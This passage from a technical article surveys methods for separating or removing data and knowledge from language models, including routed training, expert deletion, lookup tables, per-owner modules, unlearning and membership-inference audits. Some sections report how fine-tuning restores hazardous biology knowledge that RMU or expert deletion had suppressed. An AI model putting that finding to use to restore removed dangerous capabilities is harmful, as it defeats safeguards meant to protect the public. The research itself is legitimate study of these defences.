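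To study mislabelling, the researchers trained a 64-million-weight model on stories in English and Spanish, left some of the Spanish unlabelled, and then tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model still knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leak of about 0.7%. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens in the ordinary way. The leak stayed below 2% with up to 40% unlabelled, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

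Shilov and colleagues explain this as absorption. Once labelled Spanish text has taught the reserved weights to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also tends to use those weights and mostly updates them. To check this, they measured the updates that each kind of text would cause, and found that Spanish would change the reserved weights far more than English would. The difference was much smaller for the other weights, so the size of the updates may not be the whole explanation.

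In the biology experiment, a model with 254 million weights learned from 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, labeled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. After deletion, the model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model would after 1% of the training computation. Models trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model after 4–5%.

Performance dropped mainly on neighbouring subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model performed like an ordinary one trained with 38% less computation. This loss was larger than the one caused by filtering out biology articles alone (7%) but smaller than the one caused by filtering out the neighbouring subjects too (67%). On general topics, the model performed like an ordinary one trained with about 5% less computation.

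The deletion was also hard to reverse. Restoring the model's original ability to predict biology text took 92 million tokens of biology fine-tuning, the same number needed after the stricter filter. A model that was made to unlearn biology with a method called RMU, applied after training, needed only 13 million. RMU trains a finished model to produce meaningless internal activity when it reads text on the unwanted subject.

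The researchers measured how well these small models predicted text, not what they could do. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a model without biology could still use biology supplied in its context. Even with the reserved part switched on, the model was poor at biology, because labelled biology text could train only a small part of the network. Looser masking reduced this problem. A developer who wants to offer the restricted material to some customers and remove it for others therefore has to compromise between teaching it well and removing it cleanly.

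*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. An operator can then switch on any combination of modules. In an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run gave about the same results as five separate runs on filtered data. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to five billion weights.

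When half of the training text had no label, GRAM removed the unwanted subjects better than filtering did. On those subjects, it performed like an ordinary model given 60% of the training computation, compared with 85% for the filtered models. The 60% figure is far from zero partly because a model needs only good general English to predict much of a virology paper. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that can cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

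### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Selective gradient masking and GRAM work only if the developer uses them from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues try to get a similar result from a finished model. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers contain many alternative blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them.

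REX adds eight new experts to each such layer. They start as copies of the experts that text on the unwanted subject uses most heavily compared with general text, and REX weakens the originals. In further training, text on the unwanted subject changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send text on the unwanted subject to the new experts and keep general text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

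The researchers tested three models with different origins on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing would get 25% right. The percentages below show the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
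| The same, after fine-tuning with the experts reattached and then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, after fine-tuning without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the new experts left between 65% and 84% of the original knowledge in place, if a score of 25% counts as knowing nothing. Much of what remained was in the old experts, and some was in attention layers and other parts that REX does not retrain before the deletion. In a control test, deleting the same number of old experts at random lowered Intern-S2's score only from 79.4% to 78.9%, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge. The clean-up step did more than the deletion to bring the scores close to guessing.

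The fine-tuning rows matter most for a model whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed, still brought back some of the biology. REX holds up best when the developer reattaches the new experts, fine-tunes the whole model and then deletes them again, because new learning about the subject tends to go into the experts. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. Fine-tuning without them took Qwen3.5 from 32.4% back to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before the clean-up. RMU alone did worse, ending at 78.8%.

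REX also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a broad exam of academic subjects from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, with most of the loss in biology and health. A similar procedure would be harder to apply to copyrighted text, because a publisher's articles are less distinctive than a scientific subject.

### Looking up phrases in a table

Engram, a design from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, separates facts from other abilities without any labels. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues start by observing that ordinary language models use several layers just to recognize a familiar name. One model needed six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" was a particular person. A table could supply this information in one step.

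Suppose the model is reading "the harbour bridge" and each word is one token. At "bridge", the software takes the last two tokens and the last three, and uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to turn each sequence into row numbers. Each row holds a list of numbers that the model has learned during training. Unrelated phrases can share a row, so the software uses eight different hashes for each length and joins the results. The table takes no account of the earlier text, so a gate decides how much of the result to use:

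α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's internal state at "bridge" and k is a version of the looked-up entry. Both are lists of d numbers. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the looked-up information by α and adds the product to its state. If the entry does not fit the context, α falls towards zero and the entry has little effect.

The researchers compared two models of 26.7 billion weights that did the same amount of computation per token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The other, an Engram model, had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion weights. The Engram model scored higher on TriviaQA (50.7% against 48.8%), a suite of reasoning problems (55.9% against 50.9%) and a reading test (59.0% against 55.7%). On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, it scored only slightly higher (19.4% against 19.2%),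 though a table of 18.5 billion weights brought the score to 21.2%. Engram therefore improved reasoning more than trivia, probably because the early layers no longer had to recognize phrases.

The researchers then switched the table off in a finished model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept only 29–44% of its original performance, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text, it kept 81–93%. This contrast between recall and reading is much sharper than the one from Goodfire's edit, but it is still a single dissociation. An operator could use such a switch to make a system rely mostly on its retrieved documents.

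The test probably overstates how much of the model's knowledge is in the table. The network was never trained with the table off, so co-adaptation could have caused some of the drop in performance, and Cheng and colleagues warn about this mismatch. A model trained without a table scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, so the rest of a network can store these facts. If the 29% figure applies to the model with the 5.7-billion-weight table, that model scored only about 15% with the table off. Training had evidently put information in the table that an ordinary model stores elsewhere, or made other parts of the network depend on the table.

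*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use tables of this kind, and *NGM* (2026) also describes the Qwen model as combining hashed phrases with a gate. But a model may learn to ignore its table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models whose gates almost closed during training. After the final stage of training, the gates averaged no more than 0.0141, and removing the table was "close to free". The report's explanations include collisions in a small table and early layers that already combined neighbouring words. Each model therefore has to be tested separately to see whether switching off its table removes facts.

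### Does the table hold memorized data?

A single Engram row holds only a list of numbers for a phrase of two or three tokens, which is far too little to meet Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization. Every training text that contains "harbour bridge" can change the same rows, as can texts with unrelated phrases that share them. The rows do not record which newspaper contributed what, so an engineer could not find the bridge article in the table and delete it. The table may still help the model recite the article, but with the table off, Cheng and colleagues tested only factual knowledge and reading comprehension, not recitation.

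In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) show that the connection between a table and the training data can be loose. They ran the million most common phrases of each length from two to four tokens through a different, already trained model. They stored that model's internal activity in the table and kept the table fixed while training a new model. In their larger experiment, the new model averaged 53.9% across nine tests, compared with 52.4% for an ordinary Engram model. The table's contents reflect what the other model learned from its training data, so a newspaper that had barred the new model's developer from training on its archive might still have influenced the table through a company it had never dealt with.

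It is easier to change facts in the table than to remove a source from it. EngramEdit rewrites a chosen fact by changing only table rows. Different wordings of a fact use different rows, and common rows serve many facts, so the method first generates several wordings and finds the change in the looked-up information that would make the model give the new answer. It then divides that change among the rows by minimizing

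‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The matrix A records which rows each wording uses, U contains the change uⱼ to each row, and B contains the change needed for each wording. The penalty λⱼ is larger for rows that many texts use. Suppose one wording uses a row for the rare phrase "old harbour bridge", with a penalty of 0.1, and a row for "harbour bridge", with a penalty of 1. If the needed change is 1, the first row changes by about 0.83 and the second by 0.08.

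On a standard set of invented changes to facts, 99.5% of the edits worked with the original wording and 97.0% with new wordings. Accuracy on related facts that should have stayed the same fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. An operator could use this method to correct what the model says about the length of the bridge closure. But the method needs a replacement answer, and the old answer may remain elsewhere in the network even after a successful edit. The method also changes the fact regardless of which source supplied it, whereas the newspaper's objection may concern only its own text.

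### What each design would need from a developer

The designs differ in what they separate, what labels they need, and how much of the separated material stays in the rest of the model. The last column uses each study's own measure, so its figures cannot be used to rank the designs.

| Design | What it separates | Who or what supplies the labels | What stays behind after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
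| Memorization Sinks | Wording of repeated texts | Software that matches copies | Up to half of the loss gap in the larger models |
| Selective gradient masking | One chosen subject | A topic classifier, which may miss some text | Less than 2% of what the unlabelled Spanish could teach, with up to 40% unlabelled |
| GRAM | Several chosen subjects | Topic labels, of which half may be missing | Ability equal to 60% of ordinary training, with half the labels missing |
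| REX | One subject in a finished model | A collection of texts on the subject | 65–84% of the biology knowledge before the clean-up step |
| Engram | Information tied to short phrases | Nobody | 29–44% of performance on factual tests |

None of these experiments separated texts by owner, which the newspaper's licence would require. Memorization Sinks comes closest to separating wording from knowledge, but its developers always switched off the whole pool. Like Goodfire's edit, this affects memorized text in general, not just one article. Switching off one article's pattern would also affect every other text that shares its neurons. Ghosal and colleagues suggest labelling texts by source or topic instead of giving each sequence its own label, but they have not tested this.

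Articles on the newspaper's own website would be easy to label by source, but labels for reprints and quotations elsewhere would be unreliable. Absorption might then help, because an unlabelled reprint resembles the labelled original. It might also draw in competitors' reports, which use much the same language, and deleting the newspaper's part would then damage what the model had learned from them. The number of owners is another obstacle, since a developer could have licences with thousands of publishers. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of subjects from four to 20 in a test on children's stories, GRAM still separated them, though less cleanly. FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts design, does divide its removable parts by data owner.

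The developer must also choose the divisions before training. If the newspaper withdraws its permission a year later, the developer can delete the newspaper's part of the model only if it set one aside at the start.

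## Removing one owner's data after training

Suppose the newspaper lets a developer train an ordinary model on its archive and withdraws permission a year later. The developer can delete the stored files within minutes, but the weights will still reflect them. Machine unlearning is the attempt to undo a text's effect on a trained model. The term covers both removing the archive's influence from the weights and stopping the model from showing what it learned from the archive.

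### Removal and suppression

Exact removal leaves a model identical, or identically distributed, to one that never trained on the data in question. Let A(D) be the model that training produces from a dataset D, F the files to remove, and U whatever the developer does to the finished model. The removal is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

The definition compares probabilities because two training runs on the same files can produce different weights. Some methods aim only to make the two probabilities close. In suppression, which involves no such comparison, the model keeps what it learned, and the developer makes that less likely to appear by training the model further, editing its weights or filtering its answers.

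Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that many proposals for unlearning confuse removing data from a model with suppressing its outputs. Retraining from scratch without the files achieves exact removal, and researchers judge methods that need less computation against it. A developer can also organize the original training so that a later removal repeats only part of the work, but cannot do this for a model that has already been trained, such as Llama 3. Most unlearning methods for generative models therefore only suppress outputs related to the data.

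Suppression does not satisfy a demand for deletion, because the information stays in the weights. An output filter may even require the operator to keep a copy of the newspaper's text to compare answers against. Exact removal takes the data out, but the retrained model can still produce text or images like those removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. These included visitors' personal photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey.

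The newspaper's choice between removal and suppression depends on its complaint. If it objects to any use of its archive without consent, only removal resolves the objection, and it may not matter that the model can still learn about the bridge from other sources. Suppression may be enough if the newspaper objects to a chatbot reciting its articles.

### Editing a finished model

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of ways to stop language models from reciting their training data. It tests 17 methods on small models: three change the original training, three train the model further, and eleven edit the model by finding and disabling the neurons or weights behind the memorized text. The changes to the original training were slow and unreliable. Further training on ordinary data worked well, but in one small language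 model it took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for the best editing method.

That method, BalancedSubnet, starts from a list of memorized passages. It trains an on-off switch for each weight to find the weights needed to recite them, with a penalty for choosing weights also needed for other text. It then sets the chosen weights to zero. The table shows results for Pythia 6.9B.

| Method | Listed passages still recited | Perplexity | Running time |
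|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| Slimming (disables neurons) | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 seconds |
| Greedy (disables weights one step at a time) | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Subnet (BalancedSubnet without the penalty) | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 minutes |

BalancedSubnet offers the best compromise, and it worked similarly well on a smaller Pythia model, cutting recitation from 53.5% to 9.1%. But the test checks only the model's most probable continuation, and Hayes and colleagues showed that this misses some memorized text. The test also covers only the listed passages, and in Goodfire's experiment the model could still recite most of the unlisted quotations after BalancedSubnet. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not test whether the model still knew the facts in the passages, so their results show that BalancedSubnet suppresses recitation, but not that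 it removes the text's influence.

### When the content comes back

Developers can test whether material was removed or only suppressed by fine-tuning the model on harmless text that does not contain it. If the material was removed, it should not reappear, because a model that had never seen it would have nothing to recover. In practice, it often does reappear.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They applied three unlearning methods to make it forget ten of the authors, and with enough unlearning it stopped giving their names. After modest fine-tuning on harmless data, it began giving the names again. The method that suppressed the names soonest was also the most vulnerable to this relearning, so how quickly a model stops giving an answer is a poor sign that it has lost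 the information.

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, also found that training on any of its sets of harmless data reversed some of the unlearning, though by different amounts. The two studies disagree about which data reverses the most. Yoon and colleagues attribute this partly to *BLUR* using more training steps for some sets than others. The return of biology knowledge to Qwen3.5 after RMU fits the pattern both studies found.

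*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning may make a model less likely to express a piece of knowledge while leaving intact the part of its predictions that contains it, so later training can make the model more likely to express it again. The theory covers knowledge gained through fine-tuning but not through pre-training, which is when a model would normally learn from a newspaper's archive.

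Yoon and colleagues also found that rewriting the material in many forms before unlearning it made it less likely to return and did less harm to the model's other abilities. This makes suppression more durable, but it does not establish that the weights match those of a model that never saw the text. The difference matters most to the newspaper if the developer has published the weights, because other people will fine-tune them for their own purposes and may unintentionally bring back the articles.

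### One module for each data owner

A developer that expects owners to withdraw their data can instead keep each owner's data in a separate part of the model from the start. Ordinary training does not sort data neatly this way, even in mixture-of-experts models, which are already divided into parts called experts. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), researchers grouped the experts of a large model by the text they handled and predicted each group's role before switching it off. They counted an effect only if it was larger than the effect of switching off the same number of random experts. One group, for Arabic, passed this test, but most of the others did not. *EMO* (2026) similarly reports that standard mixture-of-experts models break down when restricted to a subset of their experts, while a model trained for such use keeps working.

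*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates data by having each owner train its own expert. The method starts with an ordinary model of seven billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner receives a copy and adds a second expert to every layer, which starts as a duplicate of the public feed-forward block. The owner trains the new expert on its own data while keeping the attention layers and the public expert frozen. It sends back only the trained module, so its documents never leave its computers.

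The frozen public model gives owners a common starting point without requiring them to coordinate. When the researchers removed it and had each owner train a complete model independently, the combined model's average score on a test with four datasets fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The combined model also needs a router. In ordinary mixture-of-experts training, the router learns from all the data together, which would defeat the purpose. FlexOlmo gives each expert its own row of numbers, called a router embedding, and stacks the rows into a matrix W. For a token whose internal representation is x, the layer calculates

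r(x) = W x

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Mᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Each score in r(x) measures how well the token matches one expert's row. The softmax turns the scores into shares, and the layer's output y is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs Mᵢ(x), each multiplied by its share. An owner's row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents and then changes as the owner trains its expert. The public row stays frozen to keep scores from different owners on the same scale. A small negative adjustment to each owner's score makes the router less likely to choose that expert for text the public model could handle.

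Suppose the scores for the token "bridge" are 3 for a news expert, 2 for the public expert and −1 for a maths expert, and the layer uses the two experts with the highest scores. The news expert then gets a share of about 0.72 and the public expert 0.27. If the news owner leaves, the operator deletes the news expert and its row from every layer. The public expert's share rises to 0.95 and the maths expert gets 0.05, but neither expert's weights change.

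Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token. They evaluated it on 31 tasks, including trivia, reading, school exams, programming, and writing news articles and poems.

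The FlexOlmo paper reports an average gain of 41% over the public model. The average scores in its main results rise from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%, so the 41% figure probably comes from a different way of averaging. About half of the 10-point rise comes from mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak. In the test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore caused little loss in performance on these tasks.

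A module can reveal its owner's text while it is in place. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted near-copies among ten continuations of each. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had not seen the documents, 1.6% for a model trained fully on mathematics, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo. They advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy.

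### Does dropping a module remove the data?

Shi and colleagues state that removing a module is guaranteed to completely remove its associated data. Ai2 (2025), the nonprofit institute behind FlexOlmo, wrote in its newsletter that an owner could leave "without any major damage". When the researchers tested this by removing the news module, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

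This experiment supports the claim about damage but provides little evidence about removal. In the news test, another model graded continuations of short articles for journalistic quality, coherence and clarity. The public model scored 76.0 without any of the news dataset, and the full FlexOlmo model scored 80.7. The test therefore mostly measures how well a model writes in the style of a news report, and a model could lose several points while remembering every fact in the articles.

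The case for removal rests on the design instead, and it depends on three conditions.

**The shared parts were never trained on the data.** The basic form of FlexOlmo meets this condition. The public model finished training before any owner joined, and no owner can change the attention layers, the public expert or another owner's module. If the news owner leaves, the remaining weights are exactly those the operator would have had if that owner had never taken part. Retraining cannot guarantee this exact match, because a second run would differ from the first by chance alone.

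The guarantee is weaker if operators take the optional step of tuning the router after combining the modules. They tune it on public documents that resemble each owner's private ones, which a small classifier trained on the private data selects. The tuning adjusts every row of the router, including the public one, so when the news owner leaves, the remaining rows still carry a faint trace of its data. The operator can remove the trace by restoring the untuned rows or by repeating the tuning without that owner's sample. Tuning raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, so restoring the untuned rows would lower it by about one point.

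The approach is harder to apply during post-training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to extend it to this stage, with separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Freezing the shared layers no longer worked. With those layers frozen, a tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without such training. It scored 46.4 when it could also adjust the layers that read and write tokens. Their method therefore lets experts change shared layers and averages the different versions when it combines them.

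Deleting an expert from such a model doesn't remove its contribution to the averaged layers. With four experts, a quarter of each averaged layer would still come from the deleted one. An operator that kept each expert's own version of these layers could recalculate the average without it, then retrain the router, which also learned from all the experts' data. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), which describes a related way of merging models, recommends keeping the full average unless the operator needs perfect unlearning, so operators have an incentive to leave the deleted expert's contribution in place.

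**The public data does not contain the same information.** No module design can guarantee this. If the news module was trained on the bridge article and the web crawl included a reprint, dropping the module would remove the effect of the newspaper's copy but not the reprint's effect on the public model. Shi and colleagues separated their datasets by using a classifier to pick news articles out of the crawl, so any news article the classifier missed would have stayed in the public text. A forum thread about the closure would have stayed even with a perfect classifier, because it is not a news article. As the filtering experiments showed, a model can also learn a fact from documents that never state it.

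Other owners' modules raise the same problem. A rival newspaper may have contributed its own report of the closure, and it is entitled to leave its module in place. Dropping the first newspaper's module therefore counts as exact removal if "the data" means the files that newspaper supplied. If it means the story, in any copy, the operator must also search the public text, and retraining from scratch would require the same search.

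**Nobody later trained on the combined model's output.** The architecture cannot guarantee this either. An operator might log conversations in which the news module helped write the answers, then train the next public model on them. An owner might also use the combined model to prepare data for its own module. For the Reddit module, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as exam questions, because an earlier model had scored better after training on the rewritten version. If they had instead used FlexOlmo with its news module switched on, facts from the news articles could have ended up in the Reddit module, and dropping the news module would not have removed them.

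To meet this condition, the operator would have to record which modules were active when the model wrote each text and, after an owner leaves, keep texts written with that owner's module out of later training. The newspaper would have to rely on those records or on its contract. It would also need control over copies of its module. Ai2 published the weights of a combined FlexOlmo model, and an owner who withdraws cannot delete a module from a computer that has already downloaded it.

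### Keeping restricted text out of the weights

Some of the same researchers had tried a simpler separation two years earlier. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models only on text that carried little legal risk and put everything else in a store that the models consulted while answering. They assembled 228 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained three models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on different parts of it.

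Permitted text was plentiful but unbalanced. The mixture of public-domain text and permissively licensed software was 59% code, 27% legal documents and 0.2% news. The models therefore predicted code and legal text well but did poorly on subjects the permitted text hardly covered.

Min and colleagues compared two ways of using the store. One places retrieved passages in the context, as retrieval-augmented generation does. The other, called kNN-LM, looks for places in the stored text where the preceding words resemble the current ones, checks which token came next there, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

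p(next token) = λ · p_store + (1 − λ) · p_model

For example, suppose the store gives "eleven" a probability of 0.9, the model gives it 0.02, and λ is 0.3. The combined probability is about 0.28. If the newspaper withdraws, the operator deletes its passages, and the store contains no similar report, the probability falls back towards the model's 0.02.

Adding the store with kNN-LM closed 90% of the average perplexity gap across 14 kinds of text between SILO and Pythia, a model of similar size trained on mostly restricted text. This does not show that SILO could match Pythia at answering questions or reasoning, and the models were very small by current standards.

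SILO can remove a single article, whereas FlexOlmo can drop only a whole module. To withdraw just the bridge article from FlexOlmo, its owner would have to retrain the module. SILO's weights never depended on the restricted text, so its shared part meets the first condition without exceptions for router tuning. The other two conditions apply to SILO as much as to FlexOlmo. Openly licensed pages may quote or restate the article, and the operator must not train on answers that used the store. The operator must also remove any data that deletion leaves behind in a search index.

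### What each route costs

Retraining is the most expensive way to remove one owner's data. Shi and colleagues used 512 Nvidia H100 chips for three days to train their public model, or nearly 37,000 chip-hours for a model that is small by commercial standards. A developer could save money by handling several withdrawal requests in one run, but owners would then wait longer, and privacy laws often set deadlines for deletion. The developer would also have to find the data first. A narrow search for the newspaper's files would miss reprints, while a broad one might delete the council's own notice about the bridge.

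| Route | Cost before any withdrawal | Cost of one withdrawal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the files | None | A complete training run | Copies and restatements in other documents |
| Editing the weights (BalancedSubnet) | None | Minutes for a model of 7 billion weights, plus time to tune the method | Some recitation, facts, and material that later training can bring back |
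| Dropping a module (FlexOlmo) | Training one module per owner, and a larger model to run | Deleting the module, and undoing any router tuning | Copies and restatements in public text or other modules |
| Deleting from a store (SILO) | Weaker performance without the store, and a search during each answer | Deleting the entries and cleaning the index | Copies and restatements in the permitted text or the store |

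Modules have a clear advantage when a model must be changed repeatedly. Morrison and colleagues compared the computation needed to add subjects one at a time. Retraining processes every earlier subject again at each step, so adding four subjects takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of work, compared with four for separate experts. Their modular model scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for a model retrained from an earlier stage on everything. If ten publishers withdrew on ten different dates, FlexOlmo's operator would make ten deletions, while a developer that retrained immediately after each request would need ten full runs.

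Modules require more storage and computation, however. Each of FlexOlmo's seven modules adds about 4.3 billion weights, so a model with one module for each of a thousand publishers would need more than four trillion, even though it would still use only a few modules for each token. Nobody has shown that a router can choose well among that many modules. FlexOlmo also uses nearly three times as many weights per token as the public model alone.

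A module also needs far more text than most owners have. A local newspaper with 100,000 articles of 600 tokens each has 60 million tokens. To reach the 50 billion tokens on which each FlexOlmo expert trained, the newspaper would have to repeat its archive more than 800 times. To check that their extraction test worked, Shi and colleagues trained a model on a small dataset for 100 repetitions, and they could extract 60% of the documents. The newspaper could train its module for much less time and accept a weaker one, or pool its archive with other papers. If one paper withdrew from the pool, the group would have to train the module again without that paper's archive.

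## Checking from outside whether data was used

A newspaper that licenses its archive only for retrieval cannot see whether the operator also trains on it. Businesses that upload contracts or patient records to a chatbot are in the same position. The provider promises to look up their documents without training on them. An auditor checking this promise usually sees only the model's answers.

A model's answers about a set of documents prove little by themselves about whether it was trained on them, because it may have read the facts in its context or learned them from other sources. The auditor has to estimate how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the documents out of training.

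### Is the text more probable than it should be?

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, so the simplest tests treat a high probability as evidence that the text was included. But a text the model has never seen can also get a high probability if it is easy to predict, such as a routine weather report. Stronger tests correct for this by subtracting a reference model's log-probability for the text from the tested model's, as Morris and colleagues' measure of memorization does. Ideally, the reference is the same model trained without the text. The text's score is this difference divided by its number of tokens.

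The auditor flags texts that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of training texts flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts flagged. The AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They matched training texts with unused ones on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. Without matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling, so results from badly matched comparisons are unreliable.

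Good reference models help detect whether data was used, but only to a limited extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models of up to a billion weights. When the target model was trained on its data only once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7.

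Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to the ideal comparison. They repeated an official 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with the same data in the same order, but inserted one document, chosen by coin toss, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They used the official model, which was not trained on either document in any pair at that stage, as the reference.

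They looked most closely at 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, inserting one document from each pair into its training data once. The inserted document's score rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. But scores varied so much between documents that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, it detected 52.0% of short Stack Exchange posts and 5.5% of arXiv papers. Repetition made detection much easier, raising the rate to about 79% for arXiv papers the model had seen eight times, though that figure rests on roughly 100 pairs. A test would therefore detect the widely reprinted bridge story more easily than an exclusive, but it might not show whose copy the developer had used.

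### Testing a whole archive

The variation between documents averages out when an auditor tests many of them together, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. With the ideal reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a model was trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs.

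Using comparison texts of the same kind matters even more when testing a collection. Inserting many arXiv papers into the training data also raised the scores of arXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted, and this increase was larger than the additional increase from being inserted. When they compared 13 of these unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A newspaper that compared its articles with blog posts could likewise wrongly accuse a developer that had trained only on rival newspapers.

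Fine-tuning data may be easier to detect than pre-training data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski detected 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, at a 1% false-positive rate (*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026). GPT-2 is small and old, so the figure may not apply to current chatbots.

All these tests need token probabilities, which many commercial systems withhold. *Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's answers. Its "information isotopes" are expressions that mean the same thing in a given passage, such as "close" and "shut" in the bridge article. The auditor asks the model which expression the original used, and a model trained on the passage should choose correctly more often.

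Qi and colleagues tested six commercial models on news articles from 2022, which they assumed were in the training data, and from 2024, after the models' release. The models recovered the original nouns 76.1% of the time for the older articles and 54.5% for the newer ones. For a single paragraph, the test correctly identified whether GPT-3.5 had trained on it about 68% of the time. For collections of more than 40 paragraphs, accuracy exceeded 99% across the models. But a model could do better on the 2022 articles because it had trained on other reports of the same events. Qi and colleagues say the method also works when both sets come from the same distribution, which would answer this objection, but their main figures come from the comparison across years.

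Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, ran another membership test on OpenAI's models, using 34 copyrighted O'Reilly Media books. GPT-4o recognized the paywalled text with an AUC of 82%, which they took as evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on the books without consent.

### Why the false-positive rate matters in a dispute

An accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a developer that had not used the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot show this for a commercial model, because they would have to train the same model repeatedly without the text and have neither the training data nor the money to do so.

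The usual substitutes don't solve the problem. Texts published after the model's training ended differ from older ones in subject and style. Unpublished drafts are closer in style, but publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because so many pages discuss Harry Potter.

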